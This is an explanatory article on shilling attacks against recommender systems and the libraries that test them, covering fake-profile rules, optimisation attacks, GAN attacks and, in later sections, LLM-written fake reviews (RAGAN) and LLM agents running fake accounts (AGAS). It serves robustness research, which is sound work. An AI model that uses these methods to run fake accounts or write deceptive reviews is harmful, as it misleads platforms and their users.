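# Adversarial evaluation libraries for recommender systems: shilling attacks, sparse data and repeatable stress tests

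## How recommender systems learn from their users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, video services use them to fill the home page, and news sites use them to order headlines. Most recommenders learn from records of what their users have clicked, bought or rated. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records, and someone who opens many accounts and plans their activity can change what genuine users see. Researchers call this a shilling attack. How it works depends on what the records look like and how the recommender turns them into a list of recommendations.

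### The interaction matrix

The records form a table called the interaction matrix, with one row for each user and one column for each item. Each cell records the user's interaction with the item, such as a star rating, a click or a purchase, but most cells are empty. The invented matrix below shows five users and five films on a film service, where a 1 means that the user watched the film.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
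|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Density is the share of cells that hold an interaction, and sparsity is the share that are empty. This matrix has 12 interactions in 25 cells, so its density is 12/25, or 48%. Real matrices are far emptier. MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings widely used in recommender research, has 1,000,209 ratings from 6,040 users on 3,706 films, which is a density of 4.47%. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) reports this as a sparsity of 95.53%. The paper's second dataset, from the image-sharing site Pinterest, has a sparsity of 99.73%, even though the researchers had already dropped every user with fewer than 20 interactions.

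Published densities are worth recomputing. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) lists a density of 0.257% for its trimmed copy of MovieLens-1M, but the user, item and interaction counts in the same table row give about 2.58%, ten times higher.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as four stars out of five. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicking, buying or watching a film to the end, from which the platform infers a preference. Implicit feedback is much easier to collect because web servers log page visits anyway, as Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR*.

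Implicit feedback is also harder to interpret. Ana's 1 for film B records that she watched it, but she may have hated it. Her 0 for film D could mean that she has no interest in it, has never heard of it, or plans to watch it later. Rendle and colleagues describe the empty cells as a mixture of real negative feedback and missing values, with nothing in the data to separate the two.

Researchers often convert ratings into simple records of which items each user interacted with. In a 2017 paper, He and colleagues entered a 1 for every film a MovieLens user had rated, so one star and five stars count the same. *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a survey by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), describes the other common method, which keeps only ratings above some threshold. The type of data also matters for attacks, because a fake account on a rating site needs a score for every item it touches,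 while one on a click-based service needs only a list of items.

### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering is the practice of predicting what one user will like from the recorded behaviour of many. It needs no description of the items. The oldest family of methods, neighbourhood recommenders, does this in a way that anyone can follow with a pencil. In the user-based version the system finds the users most similar to Ana, her neighbours, and scores each film she has not seen by what those neighbours did. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, write the score of item $i$ for user $u$ as

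$$p_{ui}=\sum_{v} s_{uv}\,X_{vi}$$

where the sum runs over those neighbours $v$ who have interacted with the item, $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between the two users, and $X_{vi}$ is the neighbour's entry in the matrix (here always 1).

One measure of similarity is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of films that two users share divided by the number that at least one of them has watched. Ana and Carla share two films out of three (0.67), Ana and Ben two out of four (0.5), Ana and Dan one out of four (0.25), and Ana and Eva none (0). If the system uses two neighbours, Ana's are Carla and Ben. Ben has watched film D, so D scores 0.5. Neither neighbour has watched E, so E scores 0, and the service recommends D to Ana.

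Ben's viewing brought film D to Ana's screen. She did nothing to cause this, and Ben doesn't know that he did. Cheng and colleagues see this as both the strength and the weakness of collaborative filtering, because anyone's actions can affect other people's recommendations and the method has no built-in way to recognise a malicious user.

### Four models that recur in attack experiments

A shilling experiment needs a recommender to attack, which the literature calls the victim model. Neighbourhood methods are still used as victim models, but four other models are more common in the library experiments. All four learn a vector, a short list of numbers, for every user and every item.

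Matrix factorisation (MF), the simplest of these models, predicts the entry for user $u$ and item $i$ as the inner product of their two vectors, $\hat y_{ui}=\mathbf p_u^{\top}\mathbf q_i$. Items whose vectors point the same way as the user's therefore get high scores. Training adjusts the vectors until these products are close to the known entries.

Neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF) is the main model in the 2017 paper by He and colleagues, who argued that a fixed inner product is too rigid to capture how users and items relate. NeuMF therefore uses two parallel branches. One multiplies the user and item vectors component by component, the other passes them through several neural network layers, and a final layer combines the results. He and colleagues called the general framework neural collaborative filtering (NCF), and attack papers don't always distinguish between the two names.

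LightGCN, which He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, introduced, treats the interaction matrix as a graph in which a line joins each user to each item they have touched. At every step a user's vector becomes a weighted sum of the vectors of their items, and an item's vector a weighted sum of the vectors of its users:

$$\mathbf e_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\;\mathbf e_i^{(k)}$$

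Here $N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has interacted with, and $N_i$ is the set of users who have interacted with item $i$. The model averages the vectors from all steps and then scores items by inner product, as MF does. After two steps, Ana's vector includes contributions from the vectors of all users who have watched a film she has watched, including fake accounts.

SGL (self-supervised graph learning) adds a second training task to LightGCN. In *Self-supervised Graph Learning for Recommendation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) make two altered copies of the graph, for instance by deleting lines at random, and train the model so that a user's vectors from the two copies agree with each other and differ from those of other users. They reasoned that graph models amplify stray clicks, and that a vector that stays similar after random deletions depends less on any one click. Successors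 create the altered copies differently. SimGCL, for example, adds noise to the vectors and leaves the graph unchanged, according to *SGCL* (2025). Wu and colleagues were considering accidental noise, and deliberate attacks are harder to withstand.

### Pointwise and pairwise training

A model's structure does not settle how it learns, and the same MF model can train in two quite different ways.

Pointwise training takes one cell at a time and reduces the gap between the model's prediction and the recorded value. For ratings, this gap is usually measured by squared error, as in the MF recommender that Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) targeted in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. With implicit data, the model also needs some zeros to learn from, so He and colleagues trained NeuMF with four randomly chosen empty cells for every observed interaction.

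Rendle and colleagues objected to this treatment of empty cells because the items a recommender will later have to rank are the ones whose cells are empty during training. If those cells are all labelled 0, a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly will predict 0 for every one of them and cannot rank the items. Models trained this way can rank them only because other techniques stop the models from fitting the data too closely.

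Their alternative is pairwise training, under the name Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR). It takes a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user has touched and an item $j$ that the user has not, and it pushes the score of the first above the score of the second by minimising

$$-\ln\sigma(\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{uj})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Ana's row yields six such comparisons, since each of her three films should outrank each of the two she has not watched. The data assert nothing about D against E, and that order is left for the model to work out. An account that has watched only film E would yield four comparisons, all with E on the winning side.

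Neither method is always better. He et al. found that their pointwise version of MF did about as well as BPR when it used one sampled zero per interaction, and clearly better when it used more.

### Top-K lists and how to score them

Users see lists of items, usually without scores. In top-K recommendation, the system scores every item the user has not yet interacted with, sorts the items by score and shows the first K. Two measures of these lists are common throughout the literature.

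The hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of users whose list contains a particular item. Everything hangs on which item. In ordinary tests of accuracy it is something the user is known to have wanted. He and colleagues, for example, hid each user's latest interaction, trained on the rest and checked whether the hidden item $i_u$ came back in the list $L_u^K$:

$$\text{HR@}K=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf 1\left[\,i_u\in L_u^K\,\right]$$

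The bracket counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is the set of users. In a test of an attack, the item is the one that the attacker wants to promote, the target item $t$, and it is the same for every user:

$$\text{HR@}K(t)=\frac{1}{|U_t^-|}\sum_{u\in U_t^-}\mathbf 1\left[\,t\in L_u^K\,\right]$$

Chen and colleagues define the ratio over only the users who have not already rated the target, the set $U_t^-$, while Fang and colleagues define it over all normal users.

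A high hit ratio is desirable in an accuracy test but undesirable in an attack test, and the values can also differ greatly. In an accuracy test on MovieLens, NeuMF reached an HR@10 of 0.730, where the hidden film competed with only 100 others and random guessing would have scored about 0.10. On their version of the same data, Wang and colleagues report an HR@10 of 0.0050 for target items before any attack. Readers therefore need to check which kind of HR@10 a table reports.

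The second measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain or NDCG@K, also takes account of position. With $rel_r$ equal to 1 if the item at rank $r$ is one that counts and 0 if it is not,

$$\text{DCG@}K=\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{rel_r}{\log_2(r+1)},\qquad \text{NDCG@}K=\frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{IDCG@}K}$$

where IDCG@K is the value that DCG@K would take for the best possible ordering. When only one item counts, a hit at rank 1 is worth 1, at rank 2 it is worth 0.63, and at rank 10 only 0.29. NDCG has the same double use as the hit ratio. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, lists both among the measures for attacks on particular items and keeps them apart from measures of damage to recommendation quality overall.

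### One fake profile

Suppose an attacker wants film E to reach more people. Only Eva has watched it, and she has nothing in common with Ana. The attacker opens one account and uses it to watch films A, B, C and E.

Ana and the newcomer have both watched three of the four films that either has watched. Their similarity is therefore 0.75, which makes the newcomer Ana's nearest neighbour. Carla is second at 0.67, and Ben, at 0.5, is no longer among the neighbours counted. He was the only one who supported film D, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0. Film E's score rises from 0 to 0.75, and the service now recommends it to Ana.

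Films A, B and C, the filler items, made the account similar to Ana. An account with only E in its history would have had a similarity of zero with her and no effect on her list.

The fake account does not push E to the top of the other three users' lists. Ben's neighbours are still Dan and Ana, and he still gets film C. Dan still gets B. Carla gains the fake account as a neighbour, with a similarity of 0.5, but both her neighbours support film A, which scores 1.17 to E's 0.5. One of the four genuine users who had not seen E now has it at the top of the list, so HR@1 for the target has risen from 0 to 0.25. If Ana would have chosen D next, the service has also lost a hit when measured for accuracy.

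The example makes the attack look easier than it usually is, because the attacker knew Ana's complete viewing history and had only four other people's data to compete with. A real attacker usually sees less and has to sway thousands of users with a limited number of accounts.

An adversarial evaluation library is a software package that runs this kind of before-and-after comparison at scale. It combines datasets, attacks, victim models and measures in one pipeline, so a researcher can change one part and hold the others fixed. Three are openly available: RecAD; ARLib, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) released with their survey, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*; and ShillingREC, from Cheng and colleagues.

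## What counts as a shilling attack and how fake profiles are built

Strictly defined, a shilling attack adds fake user profiles to a recommender's training data to change what it recommends. Cheng and colleagues trace the idea to O'Mahony and colleagues, who first discussed attacks on collaborative filtering in 2002 and formally defined several basic strategies in 2004. Later papers cite Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, also from 2004, for two of the standard attack methods.

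### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile is one row of the interaction matrix. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the items in such a row into four kinds: the target item, fillers that make the account look ordinary, selected items, and the rest of the catalogue, which stays unrated. The attacker picks selected items for a property that helps the attack, such as sharing a genre with the target, but many attacks don't use them.

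In practice, the distinction between selected and filler items is not strict. In Ana's example, films A, B and C served both purposes. Fang and colleagues call every item other than the target a filler, even though they choose each one carefully.

The attack budget limits the number of fake profiles and the number of interactions in each. Fang and colleagues give the attacker $m$ fake users, each of whom rates the target item and at most $n$ others. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the limit on fake profiles as a share of the genuine users and counts the target towards the limit on interactions. Researchers usually give each fake profile the dataset's average number of interactions, so that it is no more active than the average user. In Xie and colleagues' version of MovieLens-1M, a 1% budget allows about 60 fake profiles with up to 38 interactions each.

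Sixty accounts may be manageable, but the same percentage is much harder to reach on a large service. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts, which an attacker would have to register and run.

### Promoting, demoting and disrupting

A push attack promotes its target item, and a nuke attack demotes it. On a rating site, a fake account can demote a film by giving it one star. On a click-based service, an account can only add clicks, so the attacker has to demote the target by lifting other items above it. Yang and colleagues say current research concentrates on promotion because an attacker who can promote items can also demote them in this way.

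Some attackers want to reach only certain users. Xie and colleagues also tested attacks that promote an item to one group of users while affecting the others as little as possible.

An untargeted attack aims to make recommendations worse for everyone, without singling out a particular item. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* associates targeted attacks with individual sellers and untargeted ones with rival platforms. Cheng and colleagues consider untargeted attacks rarer in practice because they demand more of the attacker, though researchers often use them to test model robustness.

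### Where the definition stops

Ordinary data contain many misleading entries because people click by accident, buy presents and lend their accounts to their children. Researchers call this natural noise. In an attack, someone chooses the errors for their effect, which can make them more harmful. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which random noise and adversarial noise both harmed an MF model trained with BPR, but the adversarial noise harmed it more.

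An attacker can also tamper with the histories of real users. Mao and colleagues mention earlier work on YouTube, Google and Amazon that inserted false clicks through cross-site request forgery, which makes a user's browser send requests the user never intended. Such an attack adds no rows to the matrix, so there are no fake users for a defence to detect.

Shilling also has to happen before training. Altering a product's photograph may raise its score in an image-based recommender that has already been trained, but this isn't shilling and doesn't require opening an account. Usage varies, though, and Wang and colleagues count doctored images as poisoning attacks in the survey that accompanies ARLib. Model poisoning is a related category, possible when users' own devices do part of the training and send updates to a central server. The attacker sends corrupted updates and need not invent a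 plausible viewing history.

Paid reviews are harder to classify. Suppose a shop owner pays a regular customer to buy a kettle and give it five stars. The customer exists, the purchase went through and the rest of the account's history is honest. The review is a corrupted entry in a genuine profile, so strictly speaking it is not shilling. If the customer instead posts the review from a second account opened just for paid reviews, that account is a fake profile, even though a real person runs it and the recommender receives the same five stars.

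Fans who organise to promote a song fit the definition less well. They share the attacker's aim, but they like the song and use their own accounts, so no profiles are fake until they open extra accounts. In a matrix that records only whether a user has played a song, one fan can count for more only by opening extra accounts, because 500 plays from one account are recorded as a 1, the same as one play.

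Experiments sidestep all of this. The researcher generates the fake rows and knows exactly which they are, whereas a platform has no such list.

### What the attacker knows

Papers describe attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the victim model's structure and parameters. Papers use the other two labels much less consistently. In the ShillingREC paper, Cheng and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the recommendation algorithm but not its parameters. In RecAD, the same term means an attacker who has part of the data but no knowledge of the model.

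The label "black-box" is no clearer. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) call their method black-box in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, but the algorithm takes the clean interaction matrix as input.

| Source | Label | Interaction data | Victim's algorithm | Victim's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Grey-box | Not specified | Known | Unknown |
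| RecAD | Grey-box | Part | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xie and colleagues | Grey-box | All | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mao and colleagues | Black-box | Part | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Black-box | Clean matrix used as input | Unknown | Unknown |

The attacker that RecAD calls grey-box is the same one that Mao and colleagues call black-box. Cheng and colleagues list 22 attack methods by the knowledge each needs, and all of them need the target's data, including those described as black-box. A reader who takes "black-box" to mean that the attacker sees nothing will usually overestimate how hard the test was for the attacker.

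Sources disagree about how much an attacker needs to know about the ratings, even for the simplest attacks. Yang and colleagues list the random attack as needing the entire rating matrix, while *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* describes the early methods as needing minimal understanding of the ratings. The random attack uses the average of all ratings, but an attacker could estimate that from a sample.

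### Heuristic attacks

A heuristic attack fills in its profiles by a fixed rule. The table below gives one invented push profile for each of the five standard rules, following Cheng and colleagues' descriptions. Ratings run from one to five stars, the average rating across the site is 3.6, and the numbers in brackets are each film's average rating. A dash means the account has not rated the film.

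| Attack | Popular film | Same genre 1 | Same genre 2 | Film X (2.0) | Film Y (4.0) | Film Z (3.0) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | – | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bandwagon | 4 | – | – | 3 | – | 4 | 5 |
| Segment | – | 5 | 5 | 1 | – | – | 5 |
| Love/hate | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The random attack picks filler films by chance and draws their ratings from the distribution of all ratings on the site, so a fake account might give four stars to a film most people dislike. The average attack draws each rating from that film's own distribution. This makes the account seem to share the general opinion, but the attacker needs rating statistics for every filler film.

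The bandwagon attack mixes popular items with ordinary ones, which gives the fake account items in common with many users. Cheng and colleagues define popular items as those with high average ratings, which fits the purpose poorly because a highly rated film that few people have seen creates little overlap. The version Xie and colleagues tested takes a tenth of each profile from the most popular items and fills the rest at random.

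A segment attack is aimed at users with a particular taste. It gives high ratings to items similar to the target and low ratings to others, so the fake profiles resemble those of the users most likely to want the target. The love/hate attack is the crudest of the five. It gives every filler item the lowest rating and the target the highest, and requires no statistics.

These rules need almost no computation and apply to any recommender, but they don't check whether the profiles work. In Xie and colleagues' MovieLens test, HR@20 for the targets on LightGCN was 0.0417 before any attack, 0.0416 after the random attack and 0.0418 after the popular-item version. The attacks worked better in Nguyen and colleagues' test on an older, smaller MovieLens set, where HR@10 on an MF model rose from 0.0018 to 0.0041 with the random attack and to 0.0062 with the bandwagon attack.

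### Choosing profiles by optimisation

An optimisation attack searches for the fake profiles that will do most for the target. The problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses the data first and the victim then trains on it:

$$\min_{F}\;L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;D,F)$$

Here $D$ is the genuine data, $F$ is the set of fake rows and $\theta$ is the set of parameters the recommender learns. The right-hand side is ordinary training, where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's training loss and $\theta^{*}$ is the set of parameters that minimises it on the genuine and fake data together. On the left, $L_{\text{atk}}$ is small when the trained recommender ranks the target highly for genuine users. The attacker controls only $F$, which has to stay within the budget. Wang and colleagues write the left-hand side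 as a maximum because they maximise the attack's success, which is the same problem.

RevAdv, which Cheng and colleagues list together with a method called AIA under the year 2020, is a standard example. Xie and colleagues write its attack loss for a target $t$ as

$$L_{\text{atk}}=-\sum_{u}\ln\frac{\exp(\hat y_{ut})}{\sum_{i}\exp(\hat y_{ui})}$$

with a further sum when there are several targets. The sum runs over the genuine users. For each user, the fraction converts the scores of all items into shares that add up to 1, and the loss falls as the target's share grows. The training loss is

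$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{u,i}c_{ui}\left(X_{ui}-\mathbf p_u^{\top}\mathbf q_i\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_u\lVert\mathbf p_u\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert\mathbf q_i\rVert^2\right)$$

This is weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF) with squared error. The weight $c_{ui}$ differs between filled and empty cells, and the second term, with strength $\lambda$, penalises very large vectors. In these tests, WRMF is the surrogate, a stand-in that the attacker trains because they cannot see the real victim model.

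Nobody can try every possible set of profiles. With 60 accounts, 38 interactions each and 3,232 films, Xie and colleagues' expression for the size of the search space comes to about $10^{8000}$. RevAdv instead adjusts the fake profiles in small steps. It trains the surrogate on the genuine data and the current fakes, calculates how a slight change to each fake cell would affect the attack loss, and shifts the cells accordingly. It then keeps each account's highest-scoring cells, up to the budget, sets the rest to zero and repeats the process.

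The middle calculation is difficult because a fake cell affects the attack loss only by changing what the surrogate learns. The attacker therefore has to work out how the cell would change the outcome of training. According to Xie and colleagues, RevAdv's contribution was to calculate this change more accurately than earlier methods.

Fang and colleagues tried to maximise the hit ratio directly. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so they used approximations. They let star ratings take fractional values until the end, replaced the hit ratio with a smooth function, and built the fake users one at a time. They also concentrated on the genuine users with the most influence on the target's predicted rating. They report that on data from the review site Yelp, with fakes amounting to 0.5% of users, a randomly chosen target reached the lists of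 150 times as many people.

### Attacking a model that the attacker cannot see

Fake profiles tuned to a surrogate model may work less well on the real victim. Xie and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M with the RevAdv attack. It raised the target items' HR@10 by 32% on WRMF, the surrogate, but by only 22% on LightGCN, 18% on SGL and 16% on a model trained with BPR.

Their remedy, SharpAP (April 2026), adds a step to the optimisation:

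$$\min_{F}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*}+\Delta)$$

The method moves the trained surrogate's parameters a short distance $\Delta$ in the direction that most weakens the attack, then improves the fake profiles against this altered model. Profiles that still succeed should depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

The test used five target items and a budget of 1%, and counted a hit when at least one target appeared in a user's list. On LightGCN, HR@20 was 0.0417 without an attack, 0.0491 with RevAdv and 0.0642 with SharpAP added. On WRMF, where there was no difference between models to overcome, adding SharpAP to RevAdv raised HR@20 only from 0.0743 to 0.0783. This pattern would be expected if SharpAP helps profiles transfer between models.

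The theory behind SharpAP is less convincing, so the case for it rests on the experiments. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the attack's loss under the assumption that the victim's parameters lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. But rotating all the user and item vectors of an MF model together can move the parameters a long way without changing any inner product or recommendation. Two equally good training runs of one model can therefore end with parameters that are far apart, and there is even less reason to expect LightGCN's parameters to be close to WRMF's.

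### Promoting one item through another

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD to reduce the number of accounts an attack needs. Some target items are hard to promote because they have little to do with what the intended audience likes. The attacker therefore finds a trigger item that is easier to recommend to those users and puts both items in the same fake profiles. The recommender learns to associate the two, so when the trigger rises in the recommendations, the target rises too.

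The method finds the trigger by taking one trial optimisation step for each candidate item on a WRMF surrogate and keeping the candidate whose attack loss falls most. It then optimises the fake profiles for both items at once, weighting them equally in the main experiments.

The main test used Amazon book data and a budget of 0.1%, which came to ten fake profiles because the attacker could see only half of the users. Against WRMF, the attack raised the target's HR@20 within the intended audience from zero to 1.14%. A competing injection attack by Tang and colleagues, with the same budget, left it at zero.

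These numbers are small in absolute terms. Every hit ratio the paper reports for this test is a multiple of about 0.095%, which suggests an audience of roughly 1,050 people and about a dozen hits. The rival's score of zero also did not recur in a later experiment on the same data and model. With a randomly chosen audience, the rival reached 0.31%, compared with 0.74% for IndirectAD.

The evidence from MovieLens-1M is weaker. At a budget of 0.05%, the attacker had a single fake profile, and HR@20 on WRMF rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. That rise of 0.38 points could easily be chance, because the figure without any attack differed by 0.47 points between the two sets of runs. Mao and colleagues make a reasonable case that ten well-chosen accounts can have some effect, but they don't make one for a single account.

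### Generated profiles and generated reviews

Generative attacks learn what real profiles look like and produce imitations. Most use a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of models trained together. One produces fake profiles, the other learns to distinguish them from genuine ones, and each improves in response to the other.

AUSH (2020) builds its fakes from real user data in this way. Realism alone doesn't promote an item, so Leg-UP (2022) adds a surrogate recommender to also train the generator on whether its profiles help the target. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Amazon ratings of musical instruments, with WRMF as the victim and fakes equal to 3% of users, HR@10 was 0.265 for the random attack, 0.378 for AUSH and 0.468 for Leg-UP. Nguyen and colleagues note that AUSH's network has to be retrained for every new target, which adds to the preparation an attack needs.

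Yang and colleagues' own method, RAGAN, writes a review to go with each fake rating. It retrieves genuine reviews of similar products with the same star rating and gives them to a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash in the experiments) as examples. A review-based surrogate recommender then estimates how well the profiles promote the target, and a detector checks whether they look real. In the same musical-instruments test, RAGAN reached an HR@10 of 0.6313. The next best attack, R-Trojan, reached 0.5530, but it is an earlier method that used the much older GPT-2 to write its reviews.

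Hit ratios are this high in large part because the dataset is small, with only 1,429 users and 900 products. The average product has about 11 ratings. A 3% budget allows about 43 fake accounts, and if each of them rates the target product, it gains nearly four times as many ratings as the average product has.

The WRMF result is also weak evidence that fake reviews strengthen an attack, because WRMF doesn't use review text. The text could have helped only indirectly, through the surrogate model that guided the choice of ratings. DeepCoNN is a better test because it does use review text. On DeepCoNN, with a budget of only 0.5%, or about seven accounts, RAGAN reached an HR@10 of 0.3316 and R-Trojan reached 0.1219.

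### Attacks that learn from feedback

PoisonRec (2020) applies reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, to shilling. It treats the attack as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each one changes the situation for the next. The program chooses which item to click next based on what the fake accounts have done so far, and its reward depends on how often the recommender then shows the target. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate, but does need a recommender that keeps responding while the program learns. On the smaller MovieLens set, Nguyen and colleagues measured an HR@10 of 0.0134 for PoisonRec against an MF model, compared with 0.0041 for the random attack.

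Their own system, AGAS (September 2026), replaces this training with language models that plan as they go. A coordinator directs a group of agents, each with its own fake account and memory. In each round, an agent may test how the recommender responds, rate ordinary items as cover, promote the target or do nothing. The coordinator reassigns these roles when the target stops rising or the platform appears to be discounting the group's activity. It tracks the target's progress using the recommendation lists the fake accounts receive.

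Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS offline on public datasets. The agents acted for up to 18 rounds, and the researchers then retrained the victim models from scratch on everything the agents had added. For unpopular targets on the smaller MovieLens set, HR@10 on the MF model rose from 0.0018 to 0.0400. The best competing method, AgentAttack, which also uses a language model to plan, reached 0.0136.

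The size of that lead is uncertain. Most of the percentage improvements in the results table don't match the hit ratios above them, and the paper doesn't state what share of fake users was used for the table. The gap was far narrower in a separate comparison that ran AGAS and its two closest rivals on the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS scored 0.0415 and AgentAttack 0.0352, an 18% advantage, compared with a nearly threefold difference in the main table.

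## What a shared library standardises

Results from different attack papers are hard to compare because the experiments differ in many ways besides the attack. In the RecAD paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to researchers preparing the same dataset in different ways, testing attacks under different conditions and, in many cases, never releasing their code. If one paper reports a higher hit ratio than another, the reason may be a better attack, a smaller dataset or a larger attack budget.

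### One dataset in several versions

A dataset can change considerably before an attack starts. RecAD's copy of MovieLens-1M has nearly as many users (5,950) and films (3,702) as the full dataset, but only 567,533 of its 1,000,209 interactions. Wang and colleagues say they kept users and items with at least ten interactions, but that rule can't account for the difference. Even if the 90 missing users had rated every film, and every user had rated the four missing films, removing them would have cut fewer than 358,000 interactions, not the 432,676 that are missing.

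The team probably also dropped low ratings, as researchers often do when turning ratings into implicit feedback. Someone who followed the published description would still get a different matrix.

The version of the data also affects the attack. Fake profiles are usually as long as the average user's, which has 166 films in the full dataset and 95 in RecAD's copy. Xie and colleagues, who used another version, allowed 38 films per fake profile. Two teams that name the same dataset and follow similar rules may therefore differ more than fourfold in how many interactions they give each fake account. A library avoids this by supplying the prepared data with the code that runs the experiment.

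### Earlier tools

*SDLib* is the oldest of the forerunners. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates SDLib's code repository to April 2017 and its last update to September 2022. *SDLib*, by GitHub users Coder-Yu, somnussyq and colleagues, collects five detectors, programs that label profiles as genuine or fake. A separate script generates the fake profiles. Its example settings add one fake account per hundred genuine users and promote 20 target items, chosen from those with an average rating below 3.0 and between 3 and 50 ratings.

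The detector then receives the polluted ratings and a list of labels. SDLib has no recommender to retrain, so it can measure how many fake profiles a detector catches, but not whether the missed profiles still promote the target item. Wang and colleagues also considered its attacks outdated and its programming language obsolete.

They also criticised the code released with AUSH, for which they were promoting a replacement. It included several attacks for comparison, but they found it slow to learn and awkward to extend. Their most concrete complaint was that the release had few datasets and lacked the code used to prepare them, which leaves other researchers with the same problem as the MovieLens copies.

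*RGRecSys* (Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers robustness more broadly. The toolkit builds on RecBole, a general library with 73 recommendation models and 28 datasets, and adds five kinds of test. A researcher can measure accuracy for one group of users, change the mix of users in the test data, corrupt user or item features, delete interactions, or attack the training data.

The attack test imitates cross-site request forgery, which tampers with the histories of genuine users. The researcher chooses what share of the existing interactions to corrupt. In the demonstration, Ovaisi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training ratings in a small MovieLens dataset with random values and measured how much the models' general accuracy fell. The test has no fake profiles, target items or defences, so it isn't strictly a shilling test. It is closer to a test of natural noise, because the new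 ratings are random.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) found no robustness toolkit other than RGRecSys.

### A run through RecAD

RecAD has three modules. The data module loads and alters datasets, the model module holds the recommenders, attacks and detectors, and the workflow module connects them. The project's README contains short scripts that each run a whole experiment. One runs the AUSH attack against LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, and another adds a detector.

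The run begins with a CSV file whose columns must have certain names. The script with the detector loads the data three times. The victim's copy contains implicit feedback, the attacker's contains star ratings from a sample of 20% of the users (about 1,190 people), and the detector's contains everyone's ratings. A help command prints the size of each part of the dataset: 468,649 interactions for training, 49,390 for validation and 49,494 for testing. These add up to the total in the paper, so researchers can quickly check that they have the same version of the data.

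At this point the script has named the models, but RecAD hasn't built them. LightGCN needs a vector for every user, and the number of users changes when an attack adds accounts or a detector removes some. RecAD therefore builds the models only once the workflow module has the user count, so the researcher doesn't have to work it out for each run.

The victim model first trains on clean data, which gives the target item's hit ratio before the attack. AUSH trains on its own sample, and the function `generate_fake` produces the fake profiles. The caller has to pass it a dataset explicitly, because the attacker may not be entitled to all of the data. The function `inject_data` adds the fake profiles to the genuine ones.

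If there is no defence, the victim now retrains on the polluted data. A defence adds a step before this, in which the detector trains on the polluted data, `generate_filter` produces a version without the suspected fakes, and `filter_data` applies the change to the dataset. The victim then retrains on the filtered data. The researcher can compare the target's hit ratio on clean, attacked and filtered data to see how far the attack moved the target and how much of that the detector reversed.

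In RecAD, the workflow module controls which data each component receives. Sharing one dataset in memory between the attacker and the victim would take less code, but it could expose data that the attack isn't meant to use. Suppose an attack is meant to use data from only 20% of the users, but a coding error makes it calculate each filler film's average rating from all of them. Its fake profiles may improve for a reason unrelated to the method, and the results table would not show the error. RecAD's separation of data is meant to prevent this. The workflow module also starts the training and evaluation, which leaves fewer ways for individual models to bypass it.

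This control doesn't settle what the labels for attacker knowledge mean. Wang and colleagues class the random attack as white-box because their version may use the whole dataset, while ARLib's README classes it as black-box. RecAD's own results label the WGAN attack inconsistently, as white-box in the comparison of attacks and as grey-box, with 20% of the data, in the comparison of detectors. The share of data an attack received is a better guide to the attacker's knowledge than the label is.

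RecAD's documentation has gaps too. The script that includes the detector calls an attack named "uba", which the README doesn't list. The installable package has had only one release, version 0.0.2, and its page has no example with a detector. Researchers who want to test defences should probably install the newer code from GitHub.

### ARLib and its range of attacks

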